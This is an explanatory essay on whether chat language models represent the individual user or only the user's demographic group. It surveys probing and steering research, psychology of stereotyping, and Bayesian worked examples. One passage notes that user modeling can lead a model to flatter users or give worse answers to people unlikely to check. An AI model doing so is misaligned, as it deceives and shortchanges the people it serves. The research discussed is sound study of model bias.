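# Does a language model know its user or only the user's group? Stereotype lookup and individualized modeling

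## What it means for a language model to have a model of its user

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further to hold conversations. These assistants fit their answers to the person typing, often based on traits the person never mentioned, which researchers call implicit personalization. Since 2024, researchers have also read guesses about a user's age, gender, education and social class from the numbers inside such models, and several research teams call those guesses a "user model". The phrase covers two different things, an estimate of a particular person and a set of traits typical of some group the person seems to belong to.

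*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a conversation in which a user tells Gemma 2 9B, a small chat model from Google, that he is male. He then talks about interests that many people associate with women, such as clothing design, and asks for recommendations. Although he never retracts his statement, the model's internal representation of his gender shifts toward "female". The model does have a representation of its user, but his hobby has influenced it more than what he said about himself.

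### How a chat model comes to encode its user

Chat software joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long text, which the model extends one token, or word fragment, at a time. The model itself has no separate file on the user. The text passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the layer computes from the previous layer's activations for that token and earlier ones. By the last token of a conversation, these numbers hold whatever the network carries forward from the exchange to predict what comes next. A user representation is information about the person talking to the model that an observer can read from these activations.

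Why would it be there at all? Training rewards a network for predicting documents that a great many different people wrote, and Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that this alone pushes the network to guess at the author. Take a text that sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, one has to guess what else a person with that conviction would hold. In symbols, if z ranges over possible authors,

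p(next token | text so far) = Σ_z p(next token | text so far, z) × p(z | text so far),

and a network that narrows down z will predict better than one that averages over everybody.

Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a string of ten statements. The articles had three types of author. A types believed one set of propositions, B types believed another, and O types believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. No article named its author's type, but after Andreas trained a small recurrent network on the articles, a simple classifier could recover the type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

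This encyclopedia's writers differ only in type, so a network that identifies a writer's type has learned all there is to learn about that writer. Real people differ within any group, and by the same formula a finer guess at z would improve prediction. We can't work out from the argument about prediction how fine the guess gets in practice, because that depends on how much a conversation reveals about the person and how well the network learned in training to use it.

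### The first "user models"

The claim that chat models hold a readable model of their user began with an observation about grammar. In a public lecture, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) recall a Portuguese conversation in which ChatGPT used a masculine form for the user, then a feminine one after the user mentioned wearing a dress. They wondered whether an internal estimate of the user's gender had changed.

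In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard (2024) looked for a model of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They studied the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with known demographics are scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users of each kind. They did this with persona prompts, which describe a person and tell a model to speak as that person. They then added a sentence of the form "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and recorded LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations at the end of that sentence.

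They trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe is a classifier with a list of weights w_k and a bias b_k for each category k. It computes the score w_k · h + b_k from the activations h and picks the category with the highest score. The probe is deliberately limited in what it can compute, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in a simple form. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

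That shows the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, Chen and colleagues turned to steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it represents or does. While the model wrote its answer, they added a multiple N of the probe's weights for a chosen category at some of the layers:

h′ = h + N · w_k

The prompt stays the same and only the internal state changes. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg, a user in Boston asks how best to get to Hawaii. With the socioeconomic setting at "middle", the model lists airlines with direct or connecting flights. With the setting at "low", it states that there are no direct flights from Boston, so the edit changed a statement of fact as well as the tone. As Neplenbroek and colleagues raised N, the strength of the edit, in their steering tests, the answers focused increasingly on the target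 group until they consisted only of the group's name.

Nineteen people also chatted with the Harvard group's model while a dashboard displayed its readings. The readings' average accuracy rose from about 55% to about 80% during the chats, although participants who could see the readings may have changed how they wrote.

A follow-up paper, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), extended the work to several open models. Probes trained on role-played users identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters 89.5% of the time. Across 120 requests, editing the model's internal representation of a user attribute had the same effect on answers as writing the attribute into the prompt, and when the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested changed step by step. Chen and colleagues propose that the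 user model is a basic mechanism of "implicit social cognition".

### What a readable label leaves open

The probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they look, because an ordinary text classifier trained on the same role-played conversations did about as well (Garg 2026, *How High Is 0.6?*). The classifier counts words and letter sequences and involves no language model. In the table, "reading" probes use the appended sentence about the user, while "control" probes, which are used for steering, are applied at the end of the user's message.

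| Attribute | Most common category alone | Word-count classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The personas had written their attributes into their messages, so the probes could show almost nothing beyond the wording. Some of the cues weren't about the attribute. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of its earlier accuracy came from the style of the model that did the role-playing. Garg says explicitly that this doesn't show the absence of a user model. The Reddit result is harder to attribute to such artifacts because people wrote the comments, but it covers only gender and has no word-count comparison.

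Ordinary conversations reveal much less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real chats whose users had reported their own demographics. Probes on two small models beat the baselines, but not by much. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 when all categories were included and around 70 with two balanced categories. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, directly. On five of seven attributes, it did no better than a rule that always names the most common group.

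A model's guess about its user can shape its answers even when the guess is wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization Transluce, therefore scores a readout against the model's "revealed belief", the user attribute that its later answers presuppose. On real conversations, the readout matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of the time.

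*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines what the model assumes about the user rather than who the user is. Probes trained on openly stated traits scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar statements, but only about 0.4 when used to recover the models' own multiple-choice answers about users in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7 on that task. The models therefore do represent something about the user in everyday chats, and probes trained on artificial introductions mostly miss it. Much of this representation is common to all users. The shared part decodes as a male, European, middle-income, apolitical person with benign intent, though only benign intent decodes with high confidence. Activations in networks of this kind tend to cluster anyway, so the overlap is not a good measure of how little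 the models individualize.

Even if all of these results had favored the probes, they would not settle whether the model represents the individual user or only the user's group. A probe for age has four possible outputs (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), so a retired physicist and a retired farmhand, both 74, get the same reading, whatever else the network represents about them. Steering has a similar limit. It pushes the activations along a direction that separates one group from another, and if the effect matches that of naming the group in the prompt, the experiment has shown only the effect of a group label.

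Viégas and Wattenberg addressed a cruder worry, that the probe responds to vocabulary and not to the user at all. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce" with a sentence in which George reports that a friend has one, tried both with a list of car brands from Kia upward, and concluded that the reading concerns the user and not just the words. But inferring a rich owner from an expensive car still means going from a cue to a category. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* follows age readings in role-played chats where one user replaces another. The reading typically moves to the new age group within about one turn, but this is also a move between categories, so it doesn't settle whether the model knows more than the user's group.

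### A person or a type

On the first reading of the evidence, the model does stereotype lookup. It assigns the user the typical traits of a group they seem to belong to and largely ignores further facts about them. The man with an interest in clothing design then gets answers suited to a typical woman, or perhaps to a typical man. On the second reading, the model has an individualized model, an estimate of one person that changes with evidence about that person and can depart from the group average. It would represent him as a man who designs clothes. A system could also combine the two by starting from the group and correcting as it learns more. Neplenbroek and colleagues provide direct evidence on this question with conversations that set a stated identity against stereotyped topics, in which the topics sometimes outweighed the stated identity.

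The answer may also depend on which kind of information about the user the model tracks. Group attributes such as age or gender are the easiest to label, which is probably why most probing work starts with them. A second kind is the user's preferences and goals, such as wanting a short answer, a cheap flight, or agreement. A third is what the user knows and believes, including mistaken beliefs. Choi and colleagues connect each kind to a different hazard. Demographic guesses can lead to biased answers, inferences about preferences or opinions can lead the model to flatter the user, and tracking knowledge can lead it to give worse answers to people who are unlikely to check.

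The kinds also overlap. In an example from Andreas, an older model, GPT-3, continues a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall together. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, it has Pat predict, wrongly, that the ball will land first. The first prediction needs only the stereotype of a physicist, although both look like attributions of belief to an individual.

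If a language model builds an individualized model of its user, the user can correct a wrong impression by saying more, but if it relies on stereotype lookup, saying more may only supply further cues to a stereotype. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that markers of race, gender and age in a user's writing shift answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Neplenbroek and colleagues later measured how large such shifts are in real conversations. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and the best predictor of the advice was the topic of the earlier chat. Some of what looks like a response to the user may therefore be a response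 to the subject under discussion, a possibility that neither stereotype lookup nor individualized modeling covers.

For researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people, a simulated respondent that returns the group average may be enough to estimate that average, but not to study anything that depends on how members of the group differ. Simulating even an ordinary chatbot user is hard. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compares assistants prompted to act as users with a model trained to do so. The trained model kept to its role and intent better, and in coding and math conversations it gave a more realistic estimate of how well an assistant performs.

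The distinction also matters for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behavior from them. Stereotype lookup could get many of these attributions right. It could predict that a child won't know what a mortgage is, which would usually be correct, though it would be wrong about a child who does know. It could not represent one traveler's mistaken belief that her flight leaves on Tuesday, because no group she belongs to typically makes that mistake.

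## How people combine social categories with facts about an individual

Social psychologists studied whether people judge others as individuals or as group members decades before the question applied to chatbots. They use the term "individuating information" for facts about a person other than group membership, such as behavior, statements or history. Experimenters usually vary either the group or these facts, keep the other fixed, and measure how much the judgment changes. Three theories published between 1988 and 1996 shaped most of this work. They disagree mainly on whether people consider the group before the individual facts.

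### Starting from the category

Fiske and Neuberg, in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (1990), place impressions on a scale from relying only on a person's category to relying only on their individual attributes. Someone who hears that a new colleague is a librarian immediately thinks of whatever they associate with librarians, which is the initial categorization. The process ends there unless the colleague matters to the perceiver, who then checks whether her other attributes fit the category. Being quiet and well-read would confirm it, but if she races motorcycles, the perceiver tries to recategorize her using a subtype, a different category or a familiar person she resembles. Only if none of these fits does the perceiver go through her attributes one at a time and combine them, which Fiske and Neuberg call piecemeal integration. Even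 then, "librarian" still counts as one of those attributes.

Attention determines how far people move from judging someone by a social category to judging them by individual facts, and motivation works largely by directing attention. In an experiment by Neuberg and Fiske (1987), students expected to work with a man who had been hospitalized for schizophrenia. When a prize depended on how well they worked together, the students paid more attention to the description of him and relied on it more.

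Brewer's dual-process model, presented in the opening chapter of Wyer and Srull's *Advances in Social Cognition, Volume I* (1988), also begins with automatic identification of characteristics such as age and gender. A perceiver with no personal stake then matches the person to a stored type and, if the match is poor, to a narrower one. A perceiver who is involved with the person instead builds an impression from that person's own characteristics. In a commentary that disputes Brewer's account of social categories, Klatzky and Andersen call these two routes "typing" and "personalization". Brewer holds that the perceiver's purposes, not the characteristics of the person perceived, decide which route is taken.

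The two routes store the same information differently. In typing, the perceiver stores the motorcyclist as an odd kind of librarian, while in personalization the perceiver stores being a librarian as one of the facts about her. A linear probe for occupation could read "librarian" in both cases.

According to *The Dynamic Interactive Model of Person Construal*, both theories hold that one dominant category emerges from the available cues and shapes the impression unless something like attention or motivation intervenes.

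### A network in which everything acts at once

In Kunda and Thagard's (1996) parallel-constraint-satisfaction model, stereotypes, traits and behaviors have equal status and influence one another simultaneously, so the category no longer has priority. In *Making Sense of People*, Thagard and Kunda (1997) describe a network in which each concept that might apply to a person is a unit. Concepts that go together, such as "nurse" and "benevolent", have an excitatory link, and concepts that conflict have an inhibitory one. Forming an impression means accepting some concepts and rejecting others to maximize the total weight of the satisfied links. An excitatory link is satisfied when its two concepts are both accepted or both rejected, and an inhibitory link is satisfied when one is accepted and the other rejected.

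No efficient method is guaranteed to find the best split, so the network approximates it. All units start with the same small activation, such as 0.01. The network then repeatedly updates each unit's activation based on the units it is linked to, until the activations stop changing. It accepts the concepts whose final activation is above a threshold, such as zero.

Thagard and Kunda illustrate this with a study by Sagar and Schofield (1980), in which people interpreted the same push as violent when a Black person did it and as a jovial shove when a White person did it. In the network, "pushed someone" excites both interpretations. The perceiver's stereotype links "Black", but not "White", to "aggressive", so "Black" excites "aggressive", which in turn excites "violent push" and inhibits "jovial shove".

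A small calculation shows how this plays out. Give every excitatory link a weight of 0.1 and every inhibitory link a weight of −0.1, hold the observed facts at an activation of 1, and let activation decay by 10% per cycle. These values are for illustration and do not come from Kunda and Thagard's own program, IMP. Under a standard updating rule, a unit with total weighted input n settles at

a = n / (0.1 + |n|)

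For the White pusher, the readings "violent push" and "jovial shove" have opposite effects on "aggressive" and cancel out, so "aggressive" stays at zero. Each reading receives 0.1 from the push and settles at 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.50. For the Black pusher, "aggressive" settles at 0.57, so "violent push" receives 0.157 and settles at 0.61, while "jovial shove" receives 0.043 and settles at 0.30. Adding the individual fact that the two people were laughing excites "jovial shove" and inhibits "violent push".

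| What the perceiver observes | Aggressive | Violent push | Jovial shove |
|---|---|---|---|
| White person pushes someone | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Black person pushes someone | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| White person pushes someone, both laughing | −0.51 | −0.34 | 0.72 |
| Black person pushes someone, both laughing | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

With the laughter, "jovial shove" is the stronger reading for both pushers. The stereotype still has some effect, so the network accepts "aggressive" for the Black pusher but not for the White one. If the laughter's links were three times as strong, the network would reject "aggressive" for both, with "aggressive" settling at −0.34 for the Black pusher and −0.61 for the White one. The calculation has no initial step that uses the category alone.

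Thagard and Kunda's best evidence against the category-first theories comes from a study by Kunda, Sinclair and Griffin. People stereotype construction workers as more aggressive than accountants. After participants learned that a particular construction worker and a particular accountant had each failed to react to an insult, they rated the two men as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch someone or to curse. In Thagard and Kunda's network, the mild response to the insult cancels "aggressive" but leaves "working class" active, which has its own links to punching and cursing. Fiske and Neuberg's and Brewer's models don't explain why a stereotype would stop affecting one judgment but still affect another. Equal trait ratings therefore don't show that a judge has stopped using the group.

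The constraint model covers only fast, automatic impressions. It leaves out the deliberate effort an unprejudiced person makes to correct a first reaction. It also relies on existing concepts and does not explain how people form new ones.

### How much one relevant fact can do

Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn (1980) asked participants to judge how assertive a man or a woman was. Participants who knew little beyond the person's sex followed the stereotype and expected the man to be more assertive. Those who also read about a single relevant act, such as interrupting a student who was dominating a class discussion, rated men and women who had done the same thing as about equally assertive.

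Krueger and Rothbart (1988) varied the strength of a stereotype about aggressiveness and how diagnostic a person's behavior was, meaning how much it revealed about that trait. The person's group influenced judgments when the behavior revealed little about a lasting disposition, but not when it was highly diagnostic. A later study, reviewed in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025), found the same pattern with college applications that were missing, partial or nearly complete. A racial stereotype about intelligence steadily lost influence as the applications became more informative.

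A meta-analysis by Kunda and Thagard of the experiments available in 1996 found an average correlation of 0.71 between highly diagnostic individual facts and judgments. The correlation for the social category was 0.25, even when participants knew nothing else about the person. Squaring these correlations shows that the individual facts accounted for about 50% of the variation in judgments and the category for about 6%. The gap partly reflects what experimenters chose to put in the descriptions. A study comparing applicants with excellent and poor grades would find a much stronger effect of grades than one comparing a B+ with an A−. The figures don't show how much weight people give to the limited and mixed evidence they usually have about a stranger.

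### When the category changes the fact

In the network example, the category changed the interpretation of the push as well as adding to the judgment. Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993) tested this by telling participants that someone had hit a person who annoyed them. Participants judged a construction worker who did this to be more aggressive than a housewife who did, apparently because they imagined different blows. When the description made clear what had happened, the difference disappeared. This fits Locksley's result, because interrupting someone in class leaves little to imagine.

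Stereotypes can also influence judgments about causes. In *Structural Properties of Stereotypic Knowledge and Their Influences on the Construal of Social Situations*, Wittenbrink, Gist and Hilton (1997) argue, partly from an experiment on jury decisions, that stereotypes contain assumptions about what causes what that constrain how people piece together the events they are told about. Two jurors could therefore accept the same facts in a case but disagree about who started the trouble.

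Stereotypes can also influence judgments through the facts given about a person. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* (1993) found that a person's gender had only a weak influence on judgments, but that it mattered how stereotypically masculine or feminine the case information was. Participants still used gender stereotypes, but applied them to the details. Something similar may have happened in the conversation that Neplenbroek and colleagues describe, where an interest in clothing design outweighed the user's statement that he was a man.

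The same clear facts can lead people to judge members of different groups differently. *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt et al., 2015) is a meta-analysis of when this happens, covering 1,153 effect sizes from 201 studies. In one experiment it discusses, White participants rated a skillful Black job applicant above an otherwise identical White one, and an unskillful White applicant below an otherwise identical Black one. Black participants in a later study showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that people react more strongly to information that violates their expectations. The meta-analysis found considerable support for this idea and for two rival theories about how people judge members of their own and other groups, though each had limits. Because a group label can raise some ratings and lower others, a test of a judge may find an average category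 effect near zero that hides two large effects of opposite sign.

### The dispute over what remains

Lee Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers University, has argued for years that his field exaggerates the power of stereotypes over judgments of individuals. In *Unasked Questions about Stereotype Accuracy*, Jussim and colleagues (2018) say that one question psychologists neglect is whether people ever ignore a person's individual characteristics. In *Stereotypes and Person Perception*, Jussim says a sensible judge should usually ignore the stereotype when the facts about a person are clear and relevant, and use both when the facts are ambiguous. When there are no facts about the person, an accurate stereotype gives the best available guess. Jussim thinks ordinary people come close to judging others this way.

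Evidence for the last case includes a dormitory study by Brodt and Ross (1998). Students saw photographs of residents of two dormitories, one with a "preppie" reputation and one with a "hippie" reputation, and predicted their habits and attitudes. Predictions that matched the dormitory's reputation were right 66% of the time, and predictions that went against it were right 43% of the time. If each question had two possible answers, the students would have been right more often had they followed the stereotype every time. Above-chance predictions about individuals can therefore come entirely from knowledge of their group. About a third of the stereotyped predictions were still wrong, and the stereotype can't be used to identify which ones. A stereotype is also useful only to the extent that it is accurate. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) argue in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions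 of Groups and Individuals* that stereotypes often are accurate and that the continuing emphasis on their inaccuracy is unjustified.

In *The Base Rate Principle and the Fairness Principle in Social Judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) asked participants about pairs such as Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Once participants learned who had which job, their stated beliefs matched the facts. But when the facts contradicted the stereotype, their implicit beliefs, which researchers infer from reaction times, still largely followed the stereotype.

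The usual tool for this is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can under pairings that match a stereotype and pairings that contradict it. The score is

D = (mean time on contradicting pairings − mean time on matching pairings) / standard deviation of all times

Rubinstein and Jussim illustrate this with height. Someone who associates men with being tall might score 0.50. After this person learns that Joan is six feet tall and John is five feet six, the score for Joan and John should turn negative if the association reflects those facts. A score of zero would mean that the stereotype still influences the judgment.

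A pooled analysis covered 14 studies in which participants learned facts that ran against a stereotype. Implicit bias averaged d = 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, among people who knew only the group, and 0.08 among people who also knew the facts. Explicit answers in the same studies reversed completely, with effects between −0.63 and −2.39. Jussim's side can argue that individual facts almost eliminated the implicit bias, while Cao and Banaji's side can argue that the bias should have reversed given those facts, and on average it did not. Results also varied between studies. The implicit bias did reverse in some, but in others, including some on the stereotype that women are empathetic and men assertive, it shrank but persisted.

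General liking is harder to shift. Navon and colleagues used pairs of celebrities, whom people already know a lot about. Participants usually said they preferred the member of the stigmatized group, but in 13 of 23 studies they showed an implicit preference for the other celebrity. In two further studies, participants had rated the Black celebrities above the White ones. They showed no implicit preference when they saw only names, but implicitly preferred the White celebrities when they saw photographs.

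The instruments may explain part of the gap between explicit and implicit results. Reaction times are noisy, and participants who read an obviously impressive application can guess which answer is expected. Rubinstein and Jussim consider the gap too large for such artifacts to be the main explanation, which seems reasonable. In one study, the difference between a strong and a weak college applicant of the same race was d = 1.00 on the implicit measure, compared with 2.33 for estimates of IQ and 3.69 for ratings of competence. Individual facts clearly affected both kinds of measure, but how much of the stereotype remained depended on which kind the researchers used.

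### Facts that carry no information

People also rely less on a stereotype when they learn irrelevant facts about an individual. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked participants to predict how much electric shock students in different fields would tolerate. Participants expected engineers to tolerate more, but their predictions for the different fields moved closer together when a description included irrelevant biographical details. Nisbett and colleagues named this the dilution effect.

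The same effect also appears without people or stereotypes. In an experiment by Shanteau (1975), one box held 70% white and 30% red beads, and another held the reverse. After seeing two white beads drawn from an unknown box, participants put the probability that it was the mostly white one at 69.3% on average. Their average estimate fell to 64.0% after two more beads, one white and one red, and to 60.6% after another such pair. A white and a red bead cancel each other, so the correct answer is 84.5% at all three points.

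Researchers disagree about what causes the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the details in the original study made the person seem a less typical member of the category, and that more typical details can eliminate or reverse the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the usual assumption that people mention things because they are relevant. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, found that useless information about a political candidate weakened the link between participants' opinion of the party and their intention to vote for the candidate. The link weakened more when the information was of a kind that is usually revealing.

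*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports that, with simple visual stimuli, people judged mixtures of relevant and irrelevant evidence accurately but overestimated relevant evidence shown alone, apparently because they filled in the missing features. This can't fully explain the bead results, where the estimates were too low from the start.

Whatever its cause, dilution makes people who read a longer description seem better at judging the individual, because irrelevant details reduce their stereotyping without helping them know the person any better.

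### Unexpected combinations

Most people belong to several categories, and some combinations are surprising. Thagard and Kunda discuss a Harvard-educated carpenter, an example from four studies by Kunda, Miller and Claire (1990). Participants made up stories to explain the combination, for instance that the graduate belonged to the counterculture and preferred a non-professional career. Their descriptions included emergent attributes, which they did not use for either Harvard graduates or carpenters. Ratings of the two separate groups did not fully predict ratings of the combination, and participants reasoned about causes most when the combination surprised them.

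Theories in which a single category dominates have trouble explaining these results. Kunda and Thagard's network can blend two stereotypes, but blending alone doesn't produce a new idea such as a counterculture. Thagard and Kunda therefore add a step in which people who can't form a coherent impression are surprised, and the surprise leads them to look for an explanation. *Causal reasoning and social-category combination* (2009) tested combinations of gender and occupation and found that emergent attributes were more central to people's idea of the person when the two categories clashed.

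### Patterns to look for in any judge

All these experiments need only descriptions and answers, so a researcher can run them on a person or a program. The most basic one keeps the same group labels and varies how informative the fact about the individual is. As the facts become more diagnostic, the difference between people's judgments of members of different groups shrinks, whereas a judge that looks up the group would show roughly the same difference throughout. The test should ask about specific behaviors as well as traits, because the construction worker's reputation stopped affecting trait judgments but still affected predictions of behavior. It should also include both favorable and unfavorable facts about the person, so that opposite effects don't cancel.

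Researchers can test whether a social category changes how people interpret evidence by describing an act ambiguously and then precisely, in the same number of words. If the category does affect interpretation, people's judgments of different groups should differ less when the description is precise. Irrelevant details serve as a control. If they weaken the stereotype as much as relevant facts do, people are responding to the amount of description.

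To study a surprising combination, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter, researchers need ratings of each category alone and of the two together. Traits that appear only for the combination suggest that the judge has worked out how one person could be both. But a language model may have learned those traits from training text that described such a person, so testing a model requires combinations that few people have written about.

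The category-first theories also predict that the same facts will count for more when the judge has a reason to assess this particular person accurately. Experimenters have given human judges such a reason by offering a prize they would share with the person being judged. To test a language model, experimenters could change the stated purpose of the task while keeping the description of the person the same.

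## What each reading predicts

Let g be the group a user seems to belong to, e everything else the conversation reveals about them, and y the trait the model has to estimate, such as being an expert programmer. Pure stereotype lookup gives the estimate P(y | g) whatever e is, while an individualized model gives P(y | g, e), which changes with e. When e is fully informative, the group stops mattering and P(y | g, e) = P(y | e). For example, someone who has written a good compiler is an expert programmer whether they are 25 or 71. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* sets the same standard for human judges.

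The two readings are less distinct than the notation suggests. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) ask whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or just marks the group of people with that score. P(y | g, e) is also an average, taken over everyone who shares both g and e. The readings differ in how many facts about a user can change the estimate, so anyone who claims that a model does lookup has to name the groups it uses.

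### A worked example

Suppose that a 71-year-old and a 25-year-old each ask a chatbot about an obscure compiler fault. Before the question, the chance of being an expert programmer is 5% for the older user and 20% for the younger one. At either age, an expert is 200 times likelier than a non-expert to ask such a question. (All these figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(e | y, g) / P(e | not y, g)

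A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 10.5, which is a probability of 10.5 / 11.5, or 91%. For the younger user, the same multiplication raises the odds from 0.25 to 50, and the probability from 20% to 98%. Under pure lookup, the probabilities stay at 5% and 20%.

The gap between the two users has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 7. But the rule adds the same amount to both users' prior log-odds, so the gap in log-odds stays at 1.56 no matter how strong the evidence is.

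| How much likelier an expert is to ask | 71-year-old | 25-year-old | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 20% | 15 | 1.56 |
| 10 times | 34% | 71% | 37 | 1.56 |
| 76 times | 80% | 95% | 15 | 1.56 |
| 200 times | 91% | 98% | 7 | 1.56 |
| 2,000 times | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0.7 | 1.56 |

Moderate evidence more than doubles the gap in probability, even though the estimates follow Bayes' rule exactly. A researcher who expects any relevant fact to shrink the gap would wrongly conclude here that the model is using stereotype lookup, and one who expects the gap to shrink in log-odds would make the same mistake in every row. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale before running a test. The log-odds gap stays constant only if the question is equally revealing at both ages. A question about a language that many students learned in the 1970s would be weaker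 evidence of the older user's expertise, so the gap should change.

Log-odds also describe how language models respond to evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, while also steering its activations toward or away from that persona. The two effects added in log-odds, which makes an S-shaped curve in probability. A formula with four fitted parameters predicted the model's held-out answers with a correlation of 0.98. The study tested personas that the model itself took on, but if user attributes work the same way, steering a model toward "older adult" could change an answer's probability a lot when it starts at 50% and hardly at all when it starts at 98%. Each further sample counted for less than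 the one before, so a model can update too little without doing pure lookup.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave a similar problem to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models' median estimates of the probability that the man was the doctor were 73% and 67%. When the models were told that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had performed surgery, their estimates that this person was the doctor rose to nearly 100%, which pure lookup can't explain. But in at least 99% of trials, the models also estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That makes the evidence decisive, so a model applying a fixed rule that surgeons are doctors would give the same answers as one weighing the evidence. Distinguishing between the two would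 require weaker evidence.

### Why a group prior is not a fault

Aigner and Cain describe an employer who estimates a worker's skill from a test score and the worker's group:

estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × individual score

Here γ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. Suppose one group averages 40, another averages 70, and a member of each scores 80. With γ = 0.5, their estimated skills are 60 and 75. With γ = 0.9, they are 76 and 79. With γ = 0, the estimates are just the group means, which is stereotype lookup. Under the assumptions of Aigner and Cain, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error, as long as the group means are right. Whether an employer should use group membership at all is a separate question of fairness and law. But a model that rates two people differently for the same performance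 may simply be treating the evidence as unreliable. It is at fault if its estimates don't change when the evidence gets better, or if they change for the wrong reason.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, found both faults in four recent models. Each prompt described two simulated patients, and the model chose which to prioritize. Some fields in a patient's description tracked a hidden group, and the researchers controlled how well those fields predicted medical risk. They replaced one patient's group-linked values with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much the probability of choosing that patient changed. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian regression to the same 80 labeled examples the model was given.

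When the group-linked fields predicted nothing, the regression's choices did not change on average, but the models' choices shifted by 21 to 29 points. As the fields became predictive, the regression's shift grew to 23 points, while the models' shift grew by only about 0.05 points for each point of growth in the regression's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted by 24 points when the right shift was zero and by 21 when the right shift was 23, so judged on the second result alone, it would seem to weigh the evidence well. Three of the four models also clearly relied more on a field when its values read "level 1" to "level 4" than when arbitrary two-letter codes carried the same information.

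Rational use of group averages also makes one measure of stereotyping in simulated surveys harder to interpret. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 real people and had the models answer 55 World Values Survey questions. Their homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's median answers than the person's own answers are. For human answers drawn from the same group, the rate is about 50%. For GPT-5.1 it was 81%, although the profile also raised the correlation between its answers and people's real ones from 0.58 to 0.61.

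Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model gains accuracy by stereotyping. But a profile contains only group memberships, and the best guess from those alone is close to the group average, so a high rate is consistent with either reading. When the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation, the average rate across models fell from 66% to 44%. This drop is weak evidence of individualized modeling, because GPT-5 had written the user's side of the conversations from the same demographic profiles, which contained nothing about the respondents' own values. GPT-5.1's correlation with the real answers also fell, to 0.54 and 0.57 on the two conversation topics, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are closer to the person's.

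### When evidence works only through a label

There is an intermediate case in which evidence does change the estimate, but only by changing the group that the model assigns to the user. The path runs from e to g to y. The compiler question might lead a model to treat the 71-year-old as younger, and the model would then fill in what is typical of younger people. In symbols,

P(y | e) = Σ_g P(g | e) × P(y | g)

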